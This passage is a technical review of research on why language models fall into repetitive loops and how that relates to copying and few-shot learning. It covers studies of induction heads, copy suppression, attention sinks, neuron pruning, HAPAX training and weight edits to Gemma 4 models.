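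Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared repeated text that looks the same but arises in two different ways. In the spontaneous condition, they gave the model ordinary text from the Pile, a large public training dataset, and it started looping on its own. In the prompted condition, the prompt already contained repetition for the model to continue. Their main model, Pythia-1.4B, looped after 82.5% of the ordinary prompts and all of the repetitive ones.

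The conditions differ most in the early cycles. In a spontaneous loop, the model is confident of each token almost immediately, and many heads across the network are active. In prompted repetition, confidence starts low and rises around the second cycle, and only a few heads are strongly active. We would expect the prompted pattern from induction heads, because they can copy a phrase only after it has appeared once.

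Random sampling also affected the two conditions differently. Mahaut and Franzon used top-p sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*, so a higher *p* allows less likely tokens. After only a few cycles, nearly all outputs were repetitive in both conditions when *p* was below 0.5, although the repeated phrase often changed. After more cycles, prompted repetition kept to the original phrase even at high values of *p*, while the repeated phrase in spontaneous loops still varied.

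In one pair of examples, each prompt was a film title followed by "720p HD Free Download". With *p* set to 1, which allows any token, the model continued the spontaneous prompt with a different film and did not loop. For the prompted one, it repeated the title line exactly at all three settings in the example. So sampling may disturb the wording of a loop more than it disturbs copying. It is less clear whether sampling also makes spontaneous loops rarer.

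### A loop may recruit the copying heads after two cycles

Some heads contribute to both prompted repetition and spontaneous loops. In Pythia-1.4B, heads active in prompted repetition were also active in spontaneous loops, but about two cycles later. This suggests that the model starts treating its own repeated text as something to copy once a loop has produced enough of it. Consistent with this, confidence is high in both conditions in later cycles, and the broad head activity of the spontaneous loop fades or levels off.

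The smallest model, Pythia-70M, relied heavily on the same two heads in both conditions, and their activity jumped at the second cycle. Loops and copying may therefore be harder to separate in very small models. Pythia-6.9B showed hints of the contrast seen in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but Mahaut and Franzon consider those results less reliable because they ran the model at reduced numerical precision.

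Some independent evidence supports the idea that copying heads stay mostly inactive until text repeats. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far each head's output departs from its average. On natural text, induction heads rank in the bottom third of the network by this measure. On repeated text, four of them show the largest increases of any head, while the measure falls for heads that attend by position. The model was given the repeated text rather than generating it, so the experiment shows that induction heads respond to repetition but not what starts a loop.

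Mahaut and Franzon also followed the two kinds of repetition through training. Spontaneous repetition appeared early, with no clearly defined set of heads producing it. The heads used for prompted repetition specialized gradually. If a model loops before its copying heads have specialized, then not every loop requires specialized copying heads.

During spontaneous repetition, attention went disproportionately to tokens that carry little information, such as newlines. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that make models generate too much text, describes this kind of loop as a fallback. On this view, the model repeats itself because it has failed to find anything useful in the context. Useful copying is nearly the opposite, since the relevant text is there and the model finds it.

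All of this evidence comes from observing what the heads attend to and output. A head can push towards a token that the model would have chosen anyway, and a head that looks unimportant may take over when another is missing. A direct test would remove the shared heads at the first cycle in some texts and at the third in others. If copying heads become involved only late in a loop, removing them at the first cycle should not prevent the loop from starting, but removing them at either point should make it harder to sustain.

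### Removing induction heads made GPT-2 more repetitive

An independent researcher ran an ablation on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and described it on the forum LessWrong. The project began with the prompt "The capital of India is". The intact model's top prediction for the next word was "home", but without its induction heads, the model repeated "India" from the prompt.

The researcher checked whether this was typical by counting repeated tokens within short windows of text and averaging the result over several window sizes. Removing the top six induction heads raised this score by 0.31, while removing random heads of other kinds lowered it by 0.02. Restoring the original activations in the altered model recovered 96.5% of the difference. This confirms that the removal caused the change, but it is weak evidence that the heads' induction behaviour was responsible, because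 restoring what an ablation removed should undo most of its effect.

The increase peaked after about four heads were removed and then shrank. Most heads made no significant difference when removed individually. GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, showed a smaller but still significant increase.

The researcher proposes that induction heads help a model generalize as well as copy. On this account, removing a few of them makes GPT-2 behave more like older language models, which were prone to repetition. Removing more makes its output too random to contain any pattern, including a repeated one. The researcher also checked whether the model repeated itself because its predictions had narrowed to fewer tokens, but they had become slightly more spread out, so the cause remains open.

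Doan and colleagues found almost the reverse in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced loops, and removing more brought them back. Four heads are also about 3% of the 144 in GPT-2 small, so a similar share of heads was associated with the most repetition in GPT-2 small and with much less in Llama.

Model size could explain some of this. A model with 144 heads has fewer others to compensate when some are lost, so losing four may damage its general ability to predict text more than losing 31 damages Llama's. The smaller effect in GPT-2 medium fits that explanation, though two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

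The experiments also measured repetition differently. The Llama count included only ten-token phrases that recurred. The GPT-2 score rises whenever any token appears twice within a window, as "the" often does. A model that uses more common words, or names India twice, scores higher even if it isn't in a loop.

The most important difference between the experiments is probably their prompts. The GPT-2 experiment tested whether a model without induction heads drifts into repetition. In the Llama experiment, Doan and colleagues removed the heads after the texts had begun to loop, which tested whether a loop can continue without them. Both results could hold if repetition can start without induction heads but later depends on them. No experiment has tried both kinds of prompt on the same model with the same measure, so this explanation is untested.

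### Heads that hold copying back

Models also contain heads that make copying less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how one of them works in GPT-2 small, using the example "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war".

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text.
2. The copy-suppression head picks up this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
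3. It adds a vector that lowers the score of "love", so "war" becomes relatively more likely.

To see how much of the head's work this explains, they deleted everything the head does except these steps and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression kept) / (change with the head's direct effect mean-ablated)

Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text, where 100% would mean that keeping only copy suppression left the predictions unchanged. McDougall and colleagues found signs of similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia, but did not work out the mechanism in those models.

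Mahaut and Franzon also found that, during prompted repetition, some heads pushed the model's predictions away from the repeated text, and did so more strongly as the repetition continued. These could be copy-suppression heads, which respond to confident predictions of tokens that are already in the text. Mahaut and Franzon did not test this, and they leave the heads' exact role open.

Strengthening copy-suppression heads might stop loops, but both good and bad copying trigger them. McDougall and colleagues also studied sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and Mary then hands a drink to someone the model has to name. The right answer is "John", and the copy-suppression heads lowered its score, though not by enough to change the model's answer. The heads are in effect a repetition penalty inside the model, so amplifying them could do the same kind of harm as a stronger penalty in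 the software that picks the tokens.

These heads also make ablation results harder to interpret. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to a token's score and a copy-suppression head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the copying head also stops the suppression, so the score falls by only 2. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the name in the task with John and Mary, reduced copy suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Ablation can therefore understate how much a copying head contributes to both loops and useful copying.

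Choosing which heads to remove has a second complication. Some heads search for a repeated sequence as induction heads do, but then lower the score of the token that came next. The prefix-matching score does not distinguish them from induction heads because it measures only where a head attends. In GPT-2 small, the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied was also the strongest of these opposing heads. If a list of "top induction heads" included one, removing it could increase repetition directly, without any loss of general ability. This might explain part of the GPT-2 result, and testing it would only require checking whether each removed head raised or lowered the score of the token it found.

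### When a model cannot repeat a word on request

When asked to write one word over and over, some models drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to the attention sink. The sink is usually the first token of a text, and heads in many layers give it a large share of their attention.

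1. Heads in the first layer prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which marks it as the first.
2. In the next layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to the mark by adding very large values to the residual stream at that position.
3. Those large values attract attention in later layers.

A long run of one word makes the first step fail. As the run grows, the few different words before it have less and less influence, and the first layer processes a late copy of the word as if it stood alone. The sink neurons then respond to that copy as they would to a first token. This took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some words never triggered this response.

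In one sample, LLaMA-1 received the word "poem" many times and was supposed to keep repeating it. It wrote the word a few more times, switched to text about the United States in the 19th century, and soon got stuck repeating two sentences about social change and industrialization. The model copied too little and then too much, so a single setting for "how much to copy" would not have fixed both errors.

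Yona and colleagues repaired the first kind of error with a small patch. The patch takes the sink neuron's activation at the second token, where it is normally low, and uses that value at every later position, so only the true first token can become a sink. They showed the repair with sample outputs and did not report a success rate.

They also ran five standard benchmarks before and after the patch. LLaMA-2-7B's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 percentage points. Mistral-7B's scores fell by between 0.48 and 1.11 points on all five. The largest loss was 1.83 points, for LLaMA-1-7B on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common false beliefs. These losses are small, but the benchmarks do not require exact copying, so they do not test whether the patched models can still quote a passage or reproduce an order number correctly.

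The patch shows that useful copying can fail because of a component whose normal function is unrelated to finding earlier text. The patch might also make loops last longer, because the false attention sink may be what eventually stops a model from repeating one word. This is a guess, since Yona and colleagues tested requested repetition, not spontaneous loops.

### Shared, separate or sequential mechanisms

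The evidence for shared components is strongest for loops that have already started. Repetition in a prompt makes further repetition more likely even when the tokens are random, and removing induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B while it was looping stopped many of the loops, though removing random heads stopped some too. Zhang and colleagues describe an account in which a loop is in-context learning out of control, with induction heads dominating the output scores until the other heads have little effect. That account does not easily explain why GPT-2 repeated itself more without induction heads, or why Pythia models looped before their copying heads had specialized.

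Completely separate mechanisms would explain those two results, but not why some heads contribute to both kinds of repetition or why the two become more alike in later cycles. The hypothesis that a loop begins as a fallback and then engages the copying heads explains more of the evidence than either alternative. It is only moderately supported, because the evidence on timing comes from one family of older models and the two relevant ablations differ in almost everything except the type of head removed.

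The balance may also vary between models. Lazaridis and colleagues needed to edit one neuron to stop loops in the smallest Gemma 4 model but 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter one. A component that sustains loops in one model may therefore have no close counterpart in another.

Training data also matters. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations that attribute loops to repetitive training text with explanations that attribute them to the trained network, usually to its copying circuits. These can both be right, because the same paper cites evidence that the amount of repetition in training text determines whether induction heads form. It also notes that the causal experiments on training data cover few models, since researchers have to train each one themselves.

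If loops do recruit copying heads late, the best time to intervene is in the first cycle or two, when a loop and a quotation still differ inside the model. But the text has barely repeated by then, and software that waits for a phrase to recur would act at about the time the difference starts to disappear. Acting earlier would require an internal signal, such as unusually broad head activity combined with high confidence. Mahaut and Franzon did not test whether such a signal can distinguish a coming loop from ordinary predictable text.

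## Can a model copy less and still learn from examples?

A model can copy less and still learn from examples, at least on tasks where the answer is not in the prompt. Ali and colleagues removed a few percent of the neurons in one layer and improved several models' few-shot accuracy, without harming exact copying in the tests they ran. Another team gave a model no credit during training for predicting repeated text. It copied much less than an ordinary model and was better at learning to form plurals from five examples, but far worse at choosing a label that the examples had already shown. These researchers were studying few-shot learning and did not count how often the models got stuck in repetitive loops.

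### Neurons that copy an answer from the examples

Suppose a prompt reads "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", where each number is a count of vowels. The right answer is 3. Ali and colleagues call an answer of 2 or 5 a copying error, because it is wrong and matches one of the examples. They searched for the neurons responsible for these errors in four steps.

1. They wrote 400 such prompts, each with two examples. The right answer never matched either example.
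2. In prompts where the model made a copying error, they measured the gap between the probability of the example answers and the probability of the right one.
3. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the gap with integrated gradients, a small-step method like the one Wang and colleagues used on looping translations.
4. They averaged the scores over the prompts, then tried pruning (permanently zeroing) the top 1% to 10% of neurons in each layer. They kept whichever setting gave the best accuracy on 100 prompts set aside for the purpose.

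The chosen edit removed 5% of the neurons in the first layer of GPT2-small and 7% of those in a middle layer of OPT-1.3B. Ali and colleagues then used the same edit for every other task.

The raw error counts overstate how much the models copy. With two examples in the prompt, copying errors made up 38% to 78% of all errors on the vowel task, depending on the model. But the possible answers ranged only from 1 to 8, so a model that picked at random among the seven wrong answers would match an example's answer 29% of the time.

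The table shows percentage accuracy before and after pruning, with two examples in the prompt.

| Task | GPT2-small | GPT2-medium | Bloom-560M | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a letter lowercase | 94 → 98 | 91 → 98 | 86 → 92 | 24 → 83 |
| Give the next letter | 17 → 55 | 38 → 54 | 24 → 28 | 52 → 65 |
| "go" → "going" | 29 → 49 | 47 → 55 | 45 → 56 | 27 → 45 |
| Give the antonym | 10 → 29 | 62 → 65 | 56 → 61 | 70 → 71 |
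| Country → capital | 22 → 22 | 30 → 30 | 26 → 29 | 38 → 40 |
| Pick the last item in a list | 67 → 67 | 78 → 75 | 62 → 71 | 62 → 74 |

The gains were largest on tasks where the model could apply a rule to the question, and small on recalling capital cities, which a model must have already learned. They were also smaller in Llama-3-8B, a stronger model. With two examples, its average on four grammar tasks rose from 85% to 89%, and with four examples it rose from 89% to 90%.

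Pruning random neurons did not produce the same improvement. With one example, OPT-350M's accuracy at making letters uppercase rose from 24% to 51% after the targeted pruning, but was 23% after random pruning. Training the models further on vowel counting did not help with other tasks either, so practice at vowel counting does not explain the benefit of targeted pruning.

Losses were rare and small. Across the 18 tasks and eight models with published scores, the largest was 4 points, for GPT2-medium on picking the last item of a list after one example. That task requires copying from the question, so the edit may have weakened some useful copying in this model. OPT-1.3B's score on the same task improved.

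### Exact copying survived the pruning

Copying was always wrong in the vowel prompts, so the selection favoured any edit that made copying less likely, even one that would also stop a model from quoting correctly. Ali and colleagues checked for this with ICLEval, a benchmark that includes exact copying of structured and unstructured text. Scores on both kinds rose by 1 to 5 points in all three Llama models they tested. The smaller gains could be chance, but there was no sign that exact copying got worse.

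Pruning also barely affected retrieval from long prompts. On tasks that required finding and reproducing specific items, Llama-3.1-Instruct averaged 98.4% before pruning and 98.2% after. With the longest prompts, of 128,000 tokens, its score fell from 92.6% to 92.1%.

One possible reason is that the edit did not weaken the induction heads. Ali and colleagues estimated that the top 2% of these heads contributed slightly more to the answers in Llama 2 and Llama 3 after pruning. They suggest that the pruned neurons provide a shortcut, through which the model reuses an answer from the examples when it is uncertain. Pruning could remove that shortcut and leave the heads the model needs to reproduce an order number.

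They also tested whether pruning improved the model's internal representation of the task. A task vector is an activation vector recorded from a prompt with examples and inserted into a run that contains only the question. If the model then answers correctly, the vector must have carried information about the task. Pruning made these vectors more effective in OPT-2.7B and Bloom-560M for both plurals and capital cities. This is useful evidence because the question-only run has no example answers to copy, although the vector could still carry traces of them.

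The clearest harm was in Llama-3-8B, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 12%, compared with less than 2% in the other nine models. Its scores on the MMLU exam changed by no more than 0.3 points, so the damage did not extend to answering exam questions. Ordinary text repeats many names and phrases, and worse prediction of those could explain the rise in perplexity, but Ali and colleagues did not report which tokens became harder to predict.

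It is unknown whether pruning these neurons would reduce loops. The method selects neurons that make a model reuse one short answer from the prompt, and nobody has reported how much these neurons overlap with repetition neurons.

### Training a model that earns nothing for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, by Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, introduces a training method called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once. The method leaves out the loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) on any token that completes a pair seen earlier in the same text. For example, after "public static" has appeared once in a piece of code, the next "static" that follows "public" adds nothing to the loss. These tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

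The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX. HAPAX removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, a rough indication of how much ordinary text an induction head could help predict.

HAPAX also teaches the model to avoid copying. In the Harry Potter passage described earlier, "Mrs Dursley" appears before "Mrs Potter". If each name is one token, a second "Dursley" after "Mrs" does not count towards the loss, but "Potter" does. So when a token has appeared before, the loss only counts cases where the next token differs from what followed it previously, and copying would be a mistake in all of these cases.

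The results fit this reading. The HAPAX model got worse at repeating Wikipedia passages as training continued. Six of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

On strings of 25 random tokens, the HAPAX model's copying accuracy ended 66% below the ordinary model's. To check whether learning from fewer tokens alone explained the gap, the researchers trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens at random. It copied correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model at that point and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

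The HAPAX model also formed fewer induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, and they emerged suddenly. Only one head did so in the HAPAX model, and it developed gradually. Function vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model.

### New answers improved, but repeated labels suffered

Şahin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the HAPAX model could still learn from examples, so they tested both models with five examples per prompt. In some tasks, such as picking the first of three words, the answer was in the question. In 34 others, which they call abstractive, the model had to produce something new, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:".

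Some abstractive tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. The researchers therefore reran these tasks using only examples whose answers differed from the right one. The table gives percentage accuracy, with this second test in the last two columns.

| Task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer not in examples | HAPAX, answer not in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
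| Pick the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 | – | – |
| Find the person's name in a text | 72.0 | 19.9 | – | – |
| Singular → plural | 63.9 | 76.6 | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| Present → past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Country → capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Capitalize a whole word | 78.2 | 59.0 | 78.2 | 59.0 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |
| Topic of a news story | 32.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
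| Average of all 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The averages in the standard test are almost equal, but the results on individual tasks differ greatly in both directions. HAPAX improved accuracy on plurals, past tenses and capitals, but greatly reduced it on classification and on tasks where the model had to pick a word from the question.

The sentiment result matters most in practice because a normal few-shot prompt includes an example of every label. Once "positive" and "negative" have each followed the same punctuation, a model trained to avoid repeated pairs may avoid both labels. This probably explains why the HAPAX model did better when the correct label was missing from the examples.

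It also makes the 22.1% average less impressive. If all five examples are negative and the right answer is "positive", a model can score well just by not repeating the examples' label. Plurals and past tenses are better evidence of learning from examples, because each question has its own answer and both versions of the test gave the same scores.

A stricter version of HAPAX also excluded tokens that merely resembled an earlier pair, which removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. Copying accuracy fell by 89% relative to the ordinary model, but the average on the abstractive tasks also fell, to 10.9% in the standard test. The researchers warn that such heavy masking probably also removes useful training signal.

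### Did the HAPAX model loop less?

Şahin and colleagues did not measure how often either model looped. The nearest evidence is a fluency test, in which GPT-4o-mini rated 100 continuations of up to 128 tokens from each model. It rated 84% of the ordinary model's continuations as not fluent, and the HAPAX model did better. In the examples the researchers examined, the ordinary model soon began to repeat itself, while the HAPAX model wrote a more natural narrative.

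This is promising because HAPAX directly discourages the repeated pairs that make up most loops. But text can be disfluent for many reasons, and a few examples cannot establish a rate. The ordinary model was also small and trained on relatively little text, so it may have had more loops to remove than a finished commercial model.

The method made the model substantially worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model's average loss on new text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the one with random tokens left out. A gap of about 1.1 means that the HAPAX model typically gave the right token only a third as much probability as the ordinary model did. The extra loss came from repeated text. The HAPAX model predicted slightly better at the positions the researchers checked where copying could not help.

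The main results come from one training run per method, all with the same random seed. Two pairs of runs with other seeds showed the same trends in induction heads and abstractive tasks, although they used different hardware and numerical precision. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters also gave consistent results. The larger HAPAX model averaged 25.2% on the abstractive tasks, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model, and did worse on all 28 tasks where the answer was in the question. Its accuracy on sentiment was 28.8%, compared with 61.9% for the ordinary model.

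### What happens with extra copying practice?

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, more practice at copying might help a model learn from examples. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. They added snippets to the training data, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. At the start of training, a snippet came before about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other models received reversed copies or a mixture of both kinds.

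The extra practice did not reliably help. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word, the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model averaged 20.0% with ten examples per task. The models with extra practice scored between 14.7% and 15.2%. On 14 standard benchmarks, all four models of this size scored about 24%.

Sabry and Belz conclude that making induction heads more active does not make them more useful. Results from their smaller models support this, since the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number, with no consistent gain in few-shot accuracy. But at 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model had better few-shot scores and 12 heads with a positive induction score, compared with six in the model trained on forward copies. This comparison is therefore not evidence that stronger heads fail to help.

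The snippets may have hurt the models simply by replacing natural text. Every model of a given size had the same number of training updates, so a model that saw more snippets saw less real language. Reversed copies, which barely exercise induction, lowered the few-shot score about as much as forward copies. Even accuracy at picking the first of three items, which is a copying task, fell from 69.4% to 52.4% in the model trained on forward copies. A control with random tokens that never repeat would show how much of this loss is due to copying.

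### Why ablation did so much damage

Removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B reduced its accuracy on some labelling tasks almost to chance, yet a model can learn from examples with hardly any strong induction heads. One explanation for the difference is that ablation measures how much a finished model relies on a component. The model's other parts developed alongside that component and cannot adjust when it is removed, whereas a model trained without it can find another way to do the task.

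Both training studies provide some evidence for this. In the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model, removing the two strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to nearly zero. In the HAPAX model, accuracy fell more gradually as the researchers removed previous-token heads, which suggests that its accuracy depended on more heads.

Sabry and Belz removed the strongest induction head from each layer of their largest models and compared each model's few-shot scores before and after. The ordinary model lost 19.5% of its score, while the models with extra copying practice lost 8.7% to 14.5%. Removing random heads never lowered these models' scores by more than 4%. Models that contain induction heads can therefore differ in how much their few-shot scores fall without them.

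Removing induction heads during training is not enough if copying still reduces the training loss. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried resetting the weights of each induction head as it formed, but a small model then formed about three times as many as usual. When they instead penalized the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position and kept copying. HAPAX worked better because it removed the training incentive to copy.

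How much a model loses also depends on the task. Crosbie and Shutova saw the largest losses on tasks with nonsense labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", which the model could only get from the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters handle two-label tasks like these. When the model reaches the question, it works out the question's class. About 90 heads then compare this class with information stored alongside the examples and copy the matching labels. Recognising the class may take some abstraction, but the last step is copying, so a model that copies badly should struggle with these tasks.

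Nobody has tested the HAPAX model on nonsense labels, but its low scores on sentiment suggest that it would do poorly. Training against copying may even harm performance on sentiment more than ablation does. Removing Llama-3-8B's top induction heads lowered its score on film reviews with natural labels by only about 2 points, and that model had not been trained to avoid a label it had just seen.

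Weakening the copying heads of a fully trained model can also partly reveal an ability that copying had hidden. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested Pythia models on questions whose answers were new combinations of parts from the prompt. In the fully trained Pythia-2.8B, replacing the outputs of 16 induction heads with outputs from other prompts raised the model's accuracy at predicting the next part of an answer from 18% to 49% when the answer so far was correct. When the model had to write the whole answer, accuracy rose only from 5% to 11%. Its accuracy on combinations already shown in the prompt fell from 81% to 56%.

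Fine-tuning might be a less drastic way to teach a model when to copy. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares ways of choosing the examples in each training prompt. It reports that models copied labels more blindly after training on examples that were all similar to the question than after training on contrasting examples. The contrasting examples also best preserved what the models already knew and their ability to learn from the prompt.

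## Can small permanent edits stop loops without wider damage?

Small permanent edits can stop many loops, but nobody has shown that they leave a model's other abilities intact. Lazaridis and colleagues altered less than 0.1% of the neurons or experts in each of four Gemma 4 models. On prompts not used to choose the edits, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs, mostly in two models. Benchmark scores hardly changed, but the benchmarks were too small to rule out a loss of several points. One edited model finished fewer long lists, and another often skipped a useful checking step. No test measured few-shot learning or copying from the prompt.

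### Counting loops in long lists

Lazaridis and colleagues used eight prompts that ask for lists to choose the edits. Each model answered every prompt eight times with reasoning mode on and eight times with it off, producing 128 outputs of up to 1,536 tokens. The four unaltered models looped 51 times in total, always when listing the constellations or the episodes of the television series *Firefly* or *The Wire*. The other five prompts, on subjects such as Pokémon and U.S. presidents, produced no loops.

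Their detector looks for two patterns at the end of an output. A "tight" loop is an exact block of 5 to 40 tokens that keeps repeating. A "soft" loop is a numbered list with at least four consecutive entries that are identical apart from their numbers, like the constellation list that kept repeating Volans.

To check the detector, reviewers read 81 outputs without knowing how it had classified them, and judged 44 to be repetitive. The detector found 36 of those 44 and wrongly flagged five of the other 37. The eight it missed contained longer repeated blocks or repeats with small variations, so a count of zero means only that there were no loops of the two defined kinds. Four of the five false alarms came from lines where a model was checking its own list. One of the edits later turned out to disrupt this kind of check.

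### Ranking neurons and experts

For each captured loop, Lazaridis and colleagues first zeroed the attention or the feed-forward output of one layer at a time and measured how far the probability of the repeated token fell. They then scored every neuron in a promising layer:

score = −Σ (activation × gradient)

The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of the repeated token rises with the neuron's activation, and the sum is over positions in the text. The score estimates how much zeroing the neuron would change that log-probability. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 at a single position has a score of −0.2, so zeroing it should multiply the token's probability by about 0.82. The neurons with the most negative scores contribute most to the loop.

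This method scores all the neurons in one forward and one backward pass through the model. It differs from Hiraoka and Inui's ranking, which measures only how active a neuron is, not its effect on the output.

The 26B model needed a different score because it is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. Lazaridis and colleagues compared how often the router used each expert before and during a loop. For one captured loop about *The Wire*, the router sent each of three experts under 6% of the tokens before the loop and over 60% during it.

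The neuron rankings were very unstable when Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the scoring on six captured loops from E4B and six from 31B. Between loops from the same prompt, the rank correlation averaged only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The layer with the strongest effect never matched the layer they had edited. These results give little support for calling the chosen neurons a "loop circuit". Lazaridis and colleagues therefore use the ranking to generate candidates, and they judge each edit by how the edited model behaves over complete outputs.

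### The four edits

The edits zero, reverse or amplify a neuron's output, or switch off an expert, by changing the model's weights. The edited model is an ordinary model file that needs no special software, but the edits apply to every token of every prompt, even when no loop is near.

| Model | Permanent edit | Loops in 128 outputs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | Reverse one neuron in layer 10 and amplify one in layer 12 | 13 → 0 |
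| E4B | Zero three neurons in layer 18 | 14 → 2 |
| 26B | Switch off three experts in layers 21 and 22 | 10 → 3 |
| 31B | Zero 1,062 neurons in layer 36 | 14 → 1 |

These results come from the same prompts and random seeds that Lazaridis and colleagues used to choose the edits, so they overstate what a user should expect.

The layer that writes the repeated word may be the wrong one to edit, as one loop in E2B shows. The model gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing the feed-forward block in layer 13 or 15, or the attention in layer 14, nearly eliminated that prediction. But when the researchers removed neurons in layer 15, the model just settled on a different constellation.

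The successful edit was to a single neuron in layer 10. Removing this neuron changes the probability of the repeated word by less than 0.0001 at any one position, but Lazaridis and colleagues think its small effect accumulates over hundreds of tokens. Zeroing the three strongest neurons in that layer left four loops, each stuck on a constellation name. Reversing the single neuron instead removed all 13 loops. The final edit reverses it slightly less strongly and triples the output of a second neuron. These changes reduced the largest benchmark loss from 2.6 points to 0.7.

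In 31B, different lists depended on partly different neurons. Loops about *Firefly* often settled on the episode title "The Message", and loops about *The Wire* on "The Detail". With reasoning on, removing only the neurons that ranked highly for both lists left at least 9 loops in 64 outputs, compared with 13 before. Removing the top 1,000 neurons for one list and the top 100 for the other left none. The edit therefore seems specific to these two lists, and a third might need its own neurons removed.

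Lazaridis and colleagues also had to abandon their first approach to 26B. Removing 100 neurons from the feed-forward block that all tokens share lowered the model's score by 34 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tried switching off experts instead, and switching off five or ten worked no better than switching off three. Another mask, which targeted experts active during long stretches of self-correction, caused loops in five of eight Pokémon lists. The unaltered model had always written these lists without looping.

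### New prompts and random edits

Lazaridis and colleagues then kept the edits unchanged and tested them with six new prompts and new random seeds. Four prompts reworded the requests for constellations, Pokémon and episodes. The other two asked for the 50 U.S. states and the 118 chemical elements. For comparison, they made five random edits to each model, applying the same operation to the same number of units in the same layers.

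| Model | Loops in 96 outputs, unaltered | Chosen edit | Average of five random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |

E4B and 31B account for 26 of the 34 loops that disappeared. In E4B, the chosen edit beat all five random ones with reasoning on or off, which is good evidence that those three neurons matter. In 31B, it beat them all with reasoning on, the only setting in which the unaltered model looped, but random edits still removed about a third of the loops, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on which parts are edited. In 26B, random experts did about as well as the chosen ones, so there is no evidence that the ranking found the right three.

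Every loop on the held-out prompts came from the four rewordings of familiar lists, and the prompts about states and elements produced none before or after the edits. The result therefore shows that the edits reduce loops on familiar lists with new wording and new seeds, but not whether they prevent loops on other lists. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for the small number of prompts, the overall reduction of 8.9 percentage points had a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0, and no single model's reduction was clearly different from zero.

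The one-neuron edit in the paper's title did much worse. Reversing that neuron in E2B had removed all 13 loops on the prompts used to find it. On the held-out prompts, loops fell only from 6 to 4, because the edit stopped five and started three new ones. Outputs that ended on their own fell from 90 to 81 out of 96, and the average list lost between four and five distinct items.

### Unfinished lists and a lost check

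E2B's two-neuron edit also did damage when reasoning was on. The number of held-out outputs that ended on their own fell from 44 to 33 out of 48, and the average list lost 13 distinct items. The damage was concentrated in the lists of chemical elements and Pokémon. The edit had no benefit in this mode, because the unaltered model had not looped at all. After random edits of the same size, about 42 of the 48 outputs still ended on their own, so altering just any two neurons does not explain the drop.

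Some of these lists might have finished with a higher token limit. On three other list prompts, which did not include the elements or Pokémon, the edited E2B ended at least 46 of 48 outputs naturally with limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. With reasoning off, the edit caused no such problem on the held-out prompts.

The loss in 31B is closer to the central worry about suppressing repetition. Before giving its final list of constellations, the unedited model often goes through the alphabet, writing "none" for W, X, Y and Z. It listed all 88 names in five of eight runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The edited model did the alphabet check in only one of eight runs, and in the other seven it neither did the check nor finished the list.

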